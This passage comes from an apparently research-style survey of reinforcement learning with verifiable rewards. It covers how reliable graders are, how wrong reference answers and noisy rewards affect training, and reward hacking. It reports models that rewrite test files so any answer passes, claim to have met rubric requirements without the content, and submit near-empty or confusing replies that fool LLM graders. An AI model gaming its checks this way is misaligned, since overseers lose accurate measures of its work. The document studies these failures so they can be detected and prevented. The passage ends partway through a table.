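Besides problem-solving methods, a teacher model can pass on cheating and benchmark questions it has memorized to its student. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied cheating with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can either solve the problem or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. The researchers could check the true answer separately.

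They first trained eight models directly with RLVR, rewarding them whenever the test passed. Two learned to cheat. For the other six, they collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were reward hacks, which the filter missed because it used the same test the hacks had defeated.

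After fine-tuning on these solutions, the six models almost never cheated. During RLVR, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to a peak of 80 to 90% of attempts, and it exceeded 96% in the final test. Two smaller models cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. The students had also learned a particular way to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat through RLVR alone changed the target number.

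This fits the account by Egashira and colleagues, in which the damage from an exploitable error depends on how often the policy already triggers it. If a policy cheats in 1.2% of rollouts, about 18% of groups of 16 contain at least one hack, and on hard problems that hack may be the only rollout to earn a reward. Khalifa and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Higher shares led to earlier cheating in all three models tested, so the hacks themselves had an effect, not just the fine-tuning.

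Students can pick up subtler habits from solutions written to score well with a grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), an LLM grader scored science answers against a list of requirements. One model had first trained on teacher answers written to meet such lists. During later reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without supplying the content, and a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the grader was told to ignore such claims, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For a model that had started with on-policy distillation, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and the score barely changed.

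### Traits in unrelated data

A reviewer could in principle find reward hacks by reading the solutions, but some traits pass from teacher to student through data in which a reader would find no sign of them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A student model trained on 10,000 of these lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

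Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the question. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training and in 12.9% when there were no instructions. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

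Later experiments show that LoRA is not essential. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) both produced the effect while training all the weights. Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only similar networks link the same quirks in the data to the same trait. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They measured transfer by counting the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

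| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and number lists are very different from worked solutions. The results suggest that a student from another family, such as a Qwen model copying R1, is at less risk than one from its teacher's own family. On-policy distillation deserves more caution because Tang and colleagues found that it transferred preferences more consistently and with less training, and because developers often use it within a single family.

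### Access to stronger models

Distillation requires a teacher whose outputs the developer can obtain and is allowed to use. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's terms of use already barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. DeepSeek was soon accused of training on output from American companies' models. As Javaheri and colleagues recount, DeepSeek's researchers rebutted these accusations, but Anthropic and Google published new ones in 2026. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the accused developers' training procedures are not public.

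The companies object to what they call distillation attacks, in which a rival company systematically collects a model's reasoning to train its own. The rival saves most of the cost of developing the ability, and its model may lack the original's safeguards against misuse. To make copying harder, the companies show users only a summary of the reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that withholding a teacher's full reasoning offers much protection. In their experiments, students trained only on summaries and final answers did worse at first, but reinforcement learning improved them about as much as students trained on full reasoning. They also tested a method that alters a teacher's output to make it less useful for training. With mild versions, the student did worse after distillation, but reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap. Even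 the mildest version cut the teacher's performance by 10%, probably too much for a commercial product. Withholding more information would also hurt legitimate users, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone collecting training data.

Other teachers are available despite the limits on American models. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, and Guha and colleagues built their best dataset with QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Yan and colleagues still cite legal uncertainty and the price of commercial models among the reasons for using only 128 solutions.

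## Tests of graders on fixed sets of answers

Before RLVR training, a developer can test the grader on a fixed set of responses that people or stronger models have already marked as correct or incorrect. Such tests usually measure precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. A recall of 90% means a false-negative rate of 10%.

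### Correct answers that rules reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and gathered two responses per problem from a mix of weaker and stronger models. GPT-4o then decided whether each of the 8,000 responses matched the reference answer. Two people marked a sample of 1,000 responses, including some in general science, and nearly always agreed with GPT-4o.

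The tests covered three popular rule-based graders, using responses from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Precision was at least 98% in every case and above 99% in most, so an answer that these graders accept is almost certainly right. Recall, shown here in percent, was lower. Skywork-OR1 is the hardest of the mathematics collections, and the science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified.

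| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The average recall of 86% and the low of 78% that Huang and colleagues emphasize are both for the verl grader, which mostly matches text. The other two graders can interpret mathematical notation and average 92% and 93% recall in mathematics. None of the three reaches 60% in general science.

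One rejected answer came from a problem about two acute angles, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\sin\alpha = \sqrt{5}/5$ and $\sin(\alpha-\beta) = -\sqrt{10}/10$. The reference answer for $\beta$ was $\pi/4$, and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but a program has to convert the units to match them.

Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on responses from two models distilled from R1 and was higher on responses from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the more complex problems, whose answers rule-based graders often misjudge. A grader that worked well for one generation of models may therefore reject more correct answers from the next.

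In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied only answers that a rule-based check had rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each Big-Math problem four times and collected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and people who reviewed 200 of that group found one mistake. The most common cause of these false negatives was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

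The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, not the false-negative rate. The model wrote about a million responses in total. If nearly all the accepted ones were correct, the grader rejected roughly 10% of correct responses, close to the results for mathematics in the table.

Many of these errors have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so nobody had to mark the pairs by hand. Four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest scores, 53.8% and 79.9%, both came from Math-Verify, with different settings. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its errors. Another grader crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the answers but made no mistakes on the rest.

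These percentages don't predict recall in training, because models produce some of the rewritten forms more often than others. This probably explains why Math-Verify accepted 80% of equivalent answers here but 93% in the mathematics tests by Huang and colleagues.

Xin also tried wrong answers that differed from the reference answer by one. One grader rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, and 10,001 is just close enough to 10,000. The flaw would not affect AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but the grader would reward slightly wrong answers to counting problems with large answers.

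### Language models and hybrids

An LLM grader can recognize that $\pi/4$ and 45° are equal. A developer can use one to grade every response, or build a hybrid that applies rules first and uses the LLM only on responses the rules reject. A hybrid never has lower recall than its rules alone, because the LLM can only turn rejections into acceptances. However, each wrong answer the LLM accepts adds a false positive.

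The next table shows the percentages that Huang and colleagues report, averaged over the four mathematics collections. The rule-based grader was Math-Verify, which on its own had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 92.9%.

| Language model | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision in hybrid | Recall in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.5 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
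| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 92.6 | 99.0 | 95.8 |
| xVerify-3B, trained as a grader | 99.3 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| general-verifier, trained as a grader | 99.1 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

The hybrids appear almost free of false positives partly because most of the responses were correct. The language model in a hybrid judges only the responses that Math-Verify rejected, and only about one in six of these was correct. On these, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an average precision of 68% and a recall of 49%, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

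Two research groups have each published a benchmark for graders called VerifyBench. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people marked every response. The questions ask for numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections or short texts. The open language model gpt-oss-120b judged 95.9% of the responses correctly, and the rule-based Math-Verify 67.0%. Because half the responses are correct, an accuracy of $a$ implies $J = 2a - 1$, which gives 0.92 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.34 for Math-Verify. Math-Verify did much better on numbers (85.6%) than on multiple-choice questions (55.0%) and short texts (51.6%).

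Yan and colleagues also built a hard set from 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% on the main set to 72.6% on the hard set, barely better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every response. The best graders reached 87.9%. The five models used for the selection averaged 61%, but their average could hardly have exceeded 60%, because at most three of them can be right on each response. The hard set is useful for comparing graders on disputed cases, but is of little use for estimating how often they err in an ordinary training run.

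The other benchmark, from *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each comes with one long response from the model QwQ-32B, and 45% of these responses are correct. The table shows results for graders that read the whole response. The false-positive rates are estimated from the accuracy, the recall and the share of correct responses.

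| Grader | Longest output | Accuracy | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained as a grader | 8 tokens | 90.0% | 85.5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general model | 8 tokens | 83.5% | 93.7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, general model | 4,000 tokens | 91.1% | 93.7% | 11% |

Qwen2.5-7B accepted more of the correct responses than xVerify-8B, but it also accepted about four times as many of the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B did better than Qwen2.5-7B when it had enough tokens to reason, but with a limit of eight tokens it produced no usable verdicts. xVerify-8B was weakest in mathematics, where it accepted only 56% of correct responses, compared with more than 96% in chemistry.

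### What the reference answer contributes

All these graders had a reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other models lost between 5 and 19 percentage points. Without one, the grader has to work out for itself whether the response is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that different models reach much the same verdicts if an expert has written the reference answer. They compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B on Chinese school mathematics and on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

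$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the other questions. If both graders accept a quarter of the responses, chance agreement is 62.5%, and a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree on 95.5%.

This matters because only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the other questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, according to Su and colleagues.

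In the 2026 version of their paper, Su and colleagues also report high agreement with human evaluators, which is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models whose errors overlapped so much that their combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

### Replies that contain no answer

Most responses in these tests were honest attempts at a problem, but Huang and colleagues also tried replies that made no attempt, such as stray symbols or meaningless text, on 471 problems. Many LLM graders accepted some of them. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 accepted 23% of nearly empty replies, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30%. Larger models usually did better, but not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%, while the math version of the same size accepted 19%.

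The two xVerify models that Huang and colleagues tested accepted only 0.2%. xVerify gives its verdict directly. They suggest that graders that write out their reasoning first are easier to mislead, because the reply can influence the reasoning.

Training a grader on marked examples can make it more accurate but also more likely to accept nearly empty replies. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on such examples, its precision on responses that rules had rejected rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, but its acceptance of nearly empty replies also rose, from 24% to 30%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the fine-tuned version and made reward hacking easier.

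The rate at which graders accept empty replies varies widely between studies. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%, averaged over all the types of empty reply they tried. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same model accepted 66.8%, Llama-3-70B 80.6% and GPT-4o 14.6%. The studies used different replies, and the graders' instructions may also matter, since one of the prompts Huang and colleagues used included an instruction to reject nonsense. A developer should therefore test a grader with the exact instructions it will have in training.

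### Unit tests and proof checkers

Answer-matching rules usually err by rejecting correct answers. Unit tests are more likely to accept wrong programs, because they check only a few cases. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts from zero and keeps any larger number it finds will pass, although it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers.

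The error rate found in a grader depends on how thoroughly researchers check it. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@k on HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, fell by up to 29% when researchers used 80 times as many tests. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set rejected. Only about half of these programs turned out to be wrong, so the larger set also had errors.

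In a more adversarial experiment, an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise its work. These figures measure the share of tasks whose tests have gaps that a policy could find if it searched for them. The share of ordinary wrong patches that pass may be much lower.

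Adding tests helps only if the tests are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to close such gaps were defective and rejected the correct patch. But repairs can be cheap when a program runs them before anyone relies on them. One such procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean are far stricter than unit tests, but they can't detect a faulty translation of the problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. If a translator uses natural numbers where the author meant integers, a policy can earn the reward by proving a different theorem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because a policy can use them to prove any statement.

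Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. Some were trivially true statements, which inflate scores, and others were statements that cannot be proved, which lower them. Only 398 of the findings came with a mechanical proof, so the total may include false alarms. Automatic translation adds errors too. A system that translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them had a precision of 84.5%, compared with 99% for simple answer-matching rules.

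### Cost and delay

Rule-based graders don't need GPUs. Xin ran 307,420 comparisons on five CPU machines, with a five-second limit on each. An LLM grader has to read each response and write a verdict, which Yan and colleagues estimate usually takes about as much computation as the rollout.

The cost of grading depends as much on the length of the verdict as on the price of the model. The table shows the cost of writing verdicts for 5.3 million rollouts, the number in DeepSeek's first R1 run, at the earlier quoted prices of $0.18 per million tokens for a small open model and $15 for Grok 4. It leaves out the cost of reading the responses.

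| Verdict length | Small open model | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | $8 | $640 |
| 4,000 tokens | $3,800 | $318,000 |

Graders also slow training, since the policy can't learn from a group of rollouts until the verdicts arrive. Xu and colleagues considered large models too slow and expensive for grading, so they combined rules with a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that their 1.5-billion-parameter grader lengthened each training step by 6%. Huang and colleagues also combined rules with a model of that size, but their grader added 25.7% to training time, perhaps because the model wrote out its reasoning. Their runs took about three days on 32 H100 chips. If that is the time with rules alone, the language model added about 18 hours, or 590 chip-hours.

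A hybrid grader saves few language model calls on hard tasks, because it sends the model every response that the rules don't recognize as correct. If the rules recognize 93% of correct responses, about a quarter of all responses go to the language model when the policy is right in 80% of rollouts, and about nine in ten when it is right in only 10%.

### When the policy changes

The policy changes during training, and a grader with the same error rates is less precise on tasks that the policy rarely solves. For example, the hybrid with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a precision of 98.0% on the test responses. Assuming three-quarters of those responses were correct, the same error rates would give a precision of about 65% on tasks that the policy solves 10% of the time and 25% on tasks that it solves 2% of the time.

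A grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades and the difficulty of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A reference answer should make a grader less likely to accept persuasive mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that had measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

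Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 problems with a rule-based grader and kept a running count of the problems that had produced at least one false negative. By the end, 46.7% of the problems had done so for one model and 50.5% for the other. They suggest that the models were producing new answer formats that the rules did not recognize. But a running count can only rise, even if the grader's error rate stays constant, so it doesn't show whether the error rate increased during training.

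Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training. But a test done before training can sometimes predict the outcome. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks in which a model had to make a decision under written rules and explain it. Because the rules were computer code, the researchers could check the explanations exactly. They compared several flawed graders with this exact check, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each grader. The direction of a grader's errors and how often it ranked the worse of two explanations higher, both measured before training, predicted which of four outcomes a run would have. The rules covered only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could examine every one, which is impossible for the responses to an open-ended mathematics problem.

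## Training experiments: wrong answers and fallible graders

To measure the effect of grading errors, researchers train a model on the same tasks with and without the errors and compare the results. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong reference answers lowered a model's score by eight to ten percentage points. Plesner and colleagues found almost no loss when they inverted the rewards in a fifth of the groups. Differences in the kind of error explain much of the disagreement.

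### Wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang were responding to *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on reference answers they believed were all wrong. On MATH-500, the model scored within five points of a copy trained on correct answers. The supposedly wrong answers came from the model's own attempts at DeepScaleR problems. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers, chosen at random, and found that eight were correct.

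Some of these problems had several valid answers, and the original dataset stored only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers had failed to recognize that two forms of an answer were equivalent. To find the remaining cases, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used Math-Verify and GPT-5 to look for matches. They removed 16.4% of the tasks, which left 12,769. A final manual check of 100 GPT-5 verdicts found no mistakes.

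The first sample fits this result poorly. If 16.4% of the answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Either the sample was unusual or some correct answers are still in the cleaned dataset. If correct answers remain, training on answers that are all wrong would do more harm than Zhu and Kang measured.

They used GRPO to train one copy of the model on correct answers and another on the remaining wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower than the other on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American mathematics competition. It also did no better than a copy rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so its gains over the untrained model may have come only from practice with the format. Training with random integers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers lowered the model's scores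 by 6.7 to 27.8 points.

The average loss rose from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The figure for 10% is uncertain, because one problem on a year's AIME is worth 3.3 points and the model answered each problem only once. But the loss grew steadily over the whole range, and Zhu and Kang found no safe share of wrong answers. If 15% of the answers in a set of expert-written tasks were wrong, as the organizers' audit suggested for Humanity's Last Exam, and the errors were as harmful as those in the experiment, the loss would be about two points.

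Training on wrong answers also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Its pass@1 was slightly higher than the untrained model's, but with more attempts per problem it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Its AIME solutions averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers.

These wrong answers were especially harmful because the model already tended to give them. In the earlier example, suppose that the reference answer is 17, that three of the eight rollouts end in 17, and that two end in the correct answer, 12. Each rollout that ends in 17 gets an advantage of +1.29, and all the others, including the correct ones, get −0.77. The false-negative rate on this task is 100%, and the grader accepts half of the six wrong responses, so $J = 1 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Training therefore makes the model more likely to answer 17. Zhu and Kang observed the same pattern,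 with an average reward during training that was 149% higher with wrong answers than with correct ones, because the model could easily repeat its own mistakes.

Random integers probably did more harm because accidental matches were almost the only source of reward. One match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, and a careless guess can match a random number as easily as a careful solution can. By the reasoning above, random integers should do less harm, since few rollouts match them and most groups give no signal.

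### Human mistakes in database tasks

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made, using BIRD. Each BIRD task consists of a question in English and a database. The policy writes a database query, and the grader checks whether it returns the same result as the reference query. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 random training tasks. One of them proposed a correction for each faulty task, the other checked it, and a third person settled disagreements. They corrected 372 tasks, or 62%.

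They then trained five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions of the same 600 tasks. They tested the models on 498 other BIRD tasks, 161 of which had been corrected by outside reviewers at Arcwise. The models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected tasks than when trained on the corrected ones.

For a developer who buys tasks, this is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment, because the errors were natural and some of the models were large. But the 62% error rate is far higher than the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found. The people who corrected the training tasks also approved the corrections to the test, so both sets may treat ambiguous questions the same way. Part of the improvement could come from learning the correctors' conventions for such questions.

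### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion after inverting all the rewards on some of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50% it learned nothing, as the factor $1-2f$ predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

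Lv and colleagues' results are closer to Zhu and Kang's than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 at 40%, while Zhu and Kang's lost just over three when half of the reference answers were wrong. Lv and colleagues emphasized how much their model had gained, but it started at 4.8%, which left a lot of room for improvement. Some of the gain may have come from learning to present an answer in the expected format.

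Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of random grading errors on training for programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP and tested it on 90 others, scoring each program mainly by the share of unit tests it passed. The model scored 48.7% before training and 89.0% late in training without errors. When they inverted all of a group's test results with a probability of 5% to 20%, the late score was less than a point lower. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 40%, the model's best score during training was 8.3 points lower than without errors.

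Their data does not rule out larger losses. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, and a different set of problems could give a different result. All three researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data and would benefit if buyers tolerated imperfect graders. They state these limits plainly and say that their results don't establish a safe error rate.

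The kind of error they emphasized is also unusually mild, because it changed from one use of a task to the next. The model saw a typical task about 33 times in 260 steps, and at a 20% error rate, the rewards were correct about 27 of those times. A wrong reference answer would have misled it all 33 times. An inverted group also rewards every wrong answer equally, whereas a wrong reference answer rewards only one particular mistake.

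The losses were larger when Plesner and colleagues introduced errors separately for each rollout. The table shows the best score, in percent, during training at an error rate of 10%.

| What the errors inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results in a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one rollout | 86.4 | 86.6 |
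| Single test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Both models did worse with both kinds of rollout-level error, which can reorder the rollouts within a group, although most of the settings with errors had only one or two runs. The results for rollout-level errors are probably more realistic than the headline result, because real graders judge rollouts one at a time.

Other experiments with random errors also found losses. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That training used a fixed number of passes and no clipping, and restoring clipping raised the score with errors by about six points. Rad and colleagues tested two graders with the same $J$ of 0.3. The score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The damage can also extend beyond the training subject.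 When Cai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on noisy mathematics rewards, its score on ARC-C, a school science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the differences between the main results to the structure of the errors. Random errors mostly slow training, while wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes reduce accuracy in proportion to how common they are. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are the most dangerous. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one planted trigger reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the policy didn't learn to use it.

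The source of the reference answers therefore matters as well as their error rate. Answers from the policy itself, or from a model that behaves similarly, are likely to contain mistakes that the policy already makes. This is a particular risk with filters that accept an answer because several solutions from one model agree. A careless expert may make mistakes that the policy rarely repeats. Such mistakes would mostly waste the task, though the BIRD results show that human mistakes can also harm training.

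### Code tests that accept wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, examines naturally occurring grading errors that repeat every time the same program is graded. MBPP has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs always pass them. An extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks, rewarding one set of copies for passing the original tests and another set for passing the additional ones. Each set had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points, before collecting the data.

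The average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the additional ones. On 292 other tasks, however, the models trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. Both sets of models were graded with the additional tests, which if anything should have favoured the models trained with such tests.

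The result is less reassuring because training raised the models' scores by only about two points. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and a loss as large as the 1.5-point margin would be most of it. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger models or longer runs, which may give a policy more opportunity to learn a shortcut.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded a program that the additional tests rejected. About 48% of these programs were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests, such as inputs that the task didn't allow. Zhang's first set of rules had put the share of wrong programs at 69%, and the estimate fell as Zhang identified more such faults. In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

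Still, in about 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the additional tests. But the untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and false positives did not become more common even when Zhang extended some runs to 800 steps. The training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to seek out gaps in the tests.

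The contrast with wrong reference answers arises because leaky tests usually accept correct programs as well as some wrong ones, whereas a wrong reference answer makes the grader reject every correct response. With leaky tests, $J$ therefore stays positive on most tasks and correct programs are still rewarded. An error rate that counts both kinds of task as "faulty" would hide this difference.

### Language models as graders

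Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with several of the graders they had tested. One was Math-Verify alone, and two were hybrids of Math-Verify and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the percentage scores of the best checkpoint from each run.

| Grader | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| Math-Verify | 55.0 | 15.3 |
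| Hybrid with the original DeepSeek model | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 55.6 | 17.8 |

The hybrid with the original model scored 2.3 points higher than rules alone and increased training time by 25.7%. The gap did not close when training continued, so spending the extra time on more steps with rules alone would not have matched the hybrid. On general science questions, where Math-Verify recognizes fewer than half of the correct answers, the hybrid scored 3.6 points higher.

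Fine-tuning had made the DeepSeek model more accurate on fixed responses, but it made the hybrid worse for training. There was no sign of a problem in the first 400 steps. After about 450, the policy learned to submit almost empty or meaningless replies that the fine-tuned grader accepted. The training reward jumped while the share of correct responses fell, and training eventually collapsed.

Huang and colleagues detected the problem because they had GPT-4o regrade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. The best checkpoint's benchmark score of 55.6% would not have revealed it, since that was still slightly higher than the result with rules alone. But on Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, using the fine-tuned grader lowered the average score from 58.7% to 55.5%.

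The original DeepSeek model also accepted many nearly empty replies in the fixed tests, but the policy did not exploit this flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover it. Chance may also play a part. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy was trained against an LLM grader in ten runs that differed only in their random seed. The policy collapsed in five of them, so one successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

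xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, held up better. In Huang and colleagues' run with this grader, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's by as much as 0.004, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 without a late collapse. They recommend rules where rules are accurate enough, hybrids elsewhere, and graders of this direct kind when a language model is necessary.

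Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each program would pass its tests, without running it. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the tests ran normally. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, Qwen3 8B's score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's rewards kept rising. Both graders accepted over 90% of the correct programs they graded, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs.

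Each result comes from a single run, and the graders judged different programs because each policy changed in response to its own grader. The smaller grader's low precision could partly result from the policy's decline, since precision falls when correct programs become rare. The comparison shows that replacing the tests with a small model can seriously harm training, but not which of the model's errors caused the harm or how large a grader has to be to avoid it.

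An LLM can be a weak point in a grader even when it makes only a small part of the judgement. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and other applications. Its grader uses exact rules to check details such as which email the policy answered, and an LLM to check free text such as the content of a message. In 450 runs that people had marked, 99% of the runs this grader accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a grader that used only an LLM.

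When Froger and colleagues used an early version for training, the policy learned to exploit the language model in search tasks, where the only action to check was the final message to the user. It wrote increasingly complicated text that confused the language model into accepting the message. The exact rules offered little protection because the result depended almost entirely on the language model's judgement of that message. Adding a check on the text's style stopped the exploitation in later runs, but Froger and colleagues do not report what the check cost.

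### Reducing the damage

Researchers have tried to correct the reference answers, the grader and the training algorithm. The table lists the main results and their costs. The figures for Xu, Cai and the retrained grader come from Gupta and Joshi.

| Method | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
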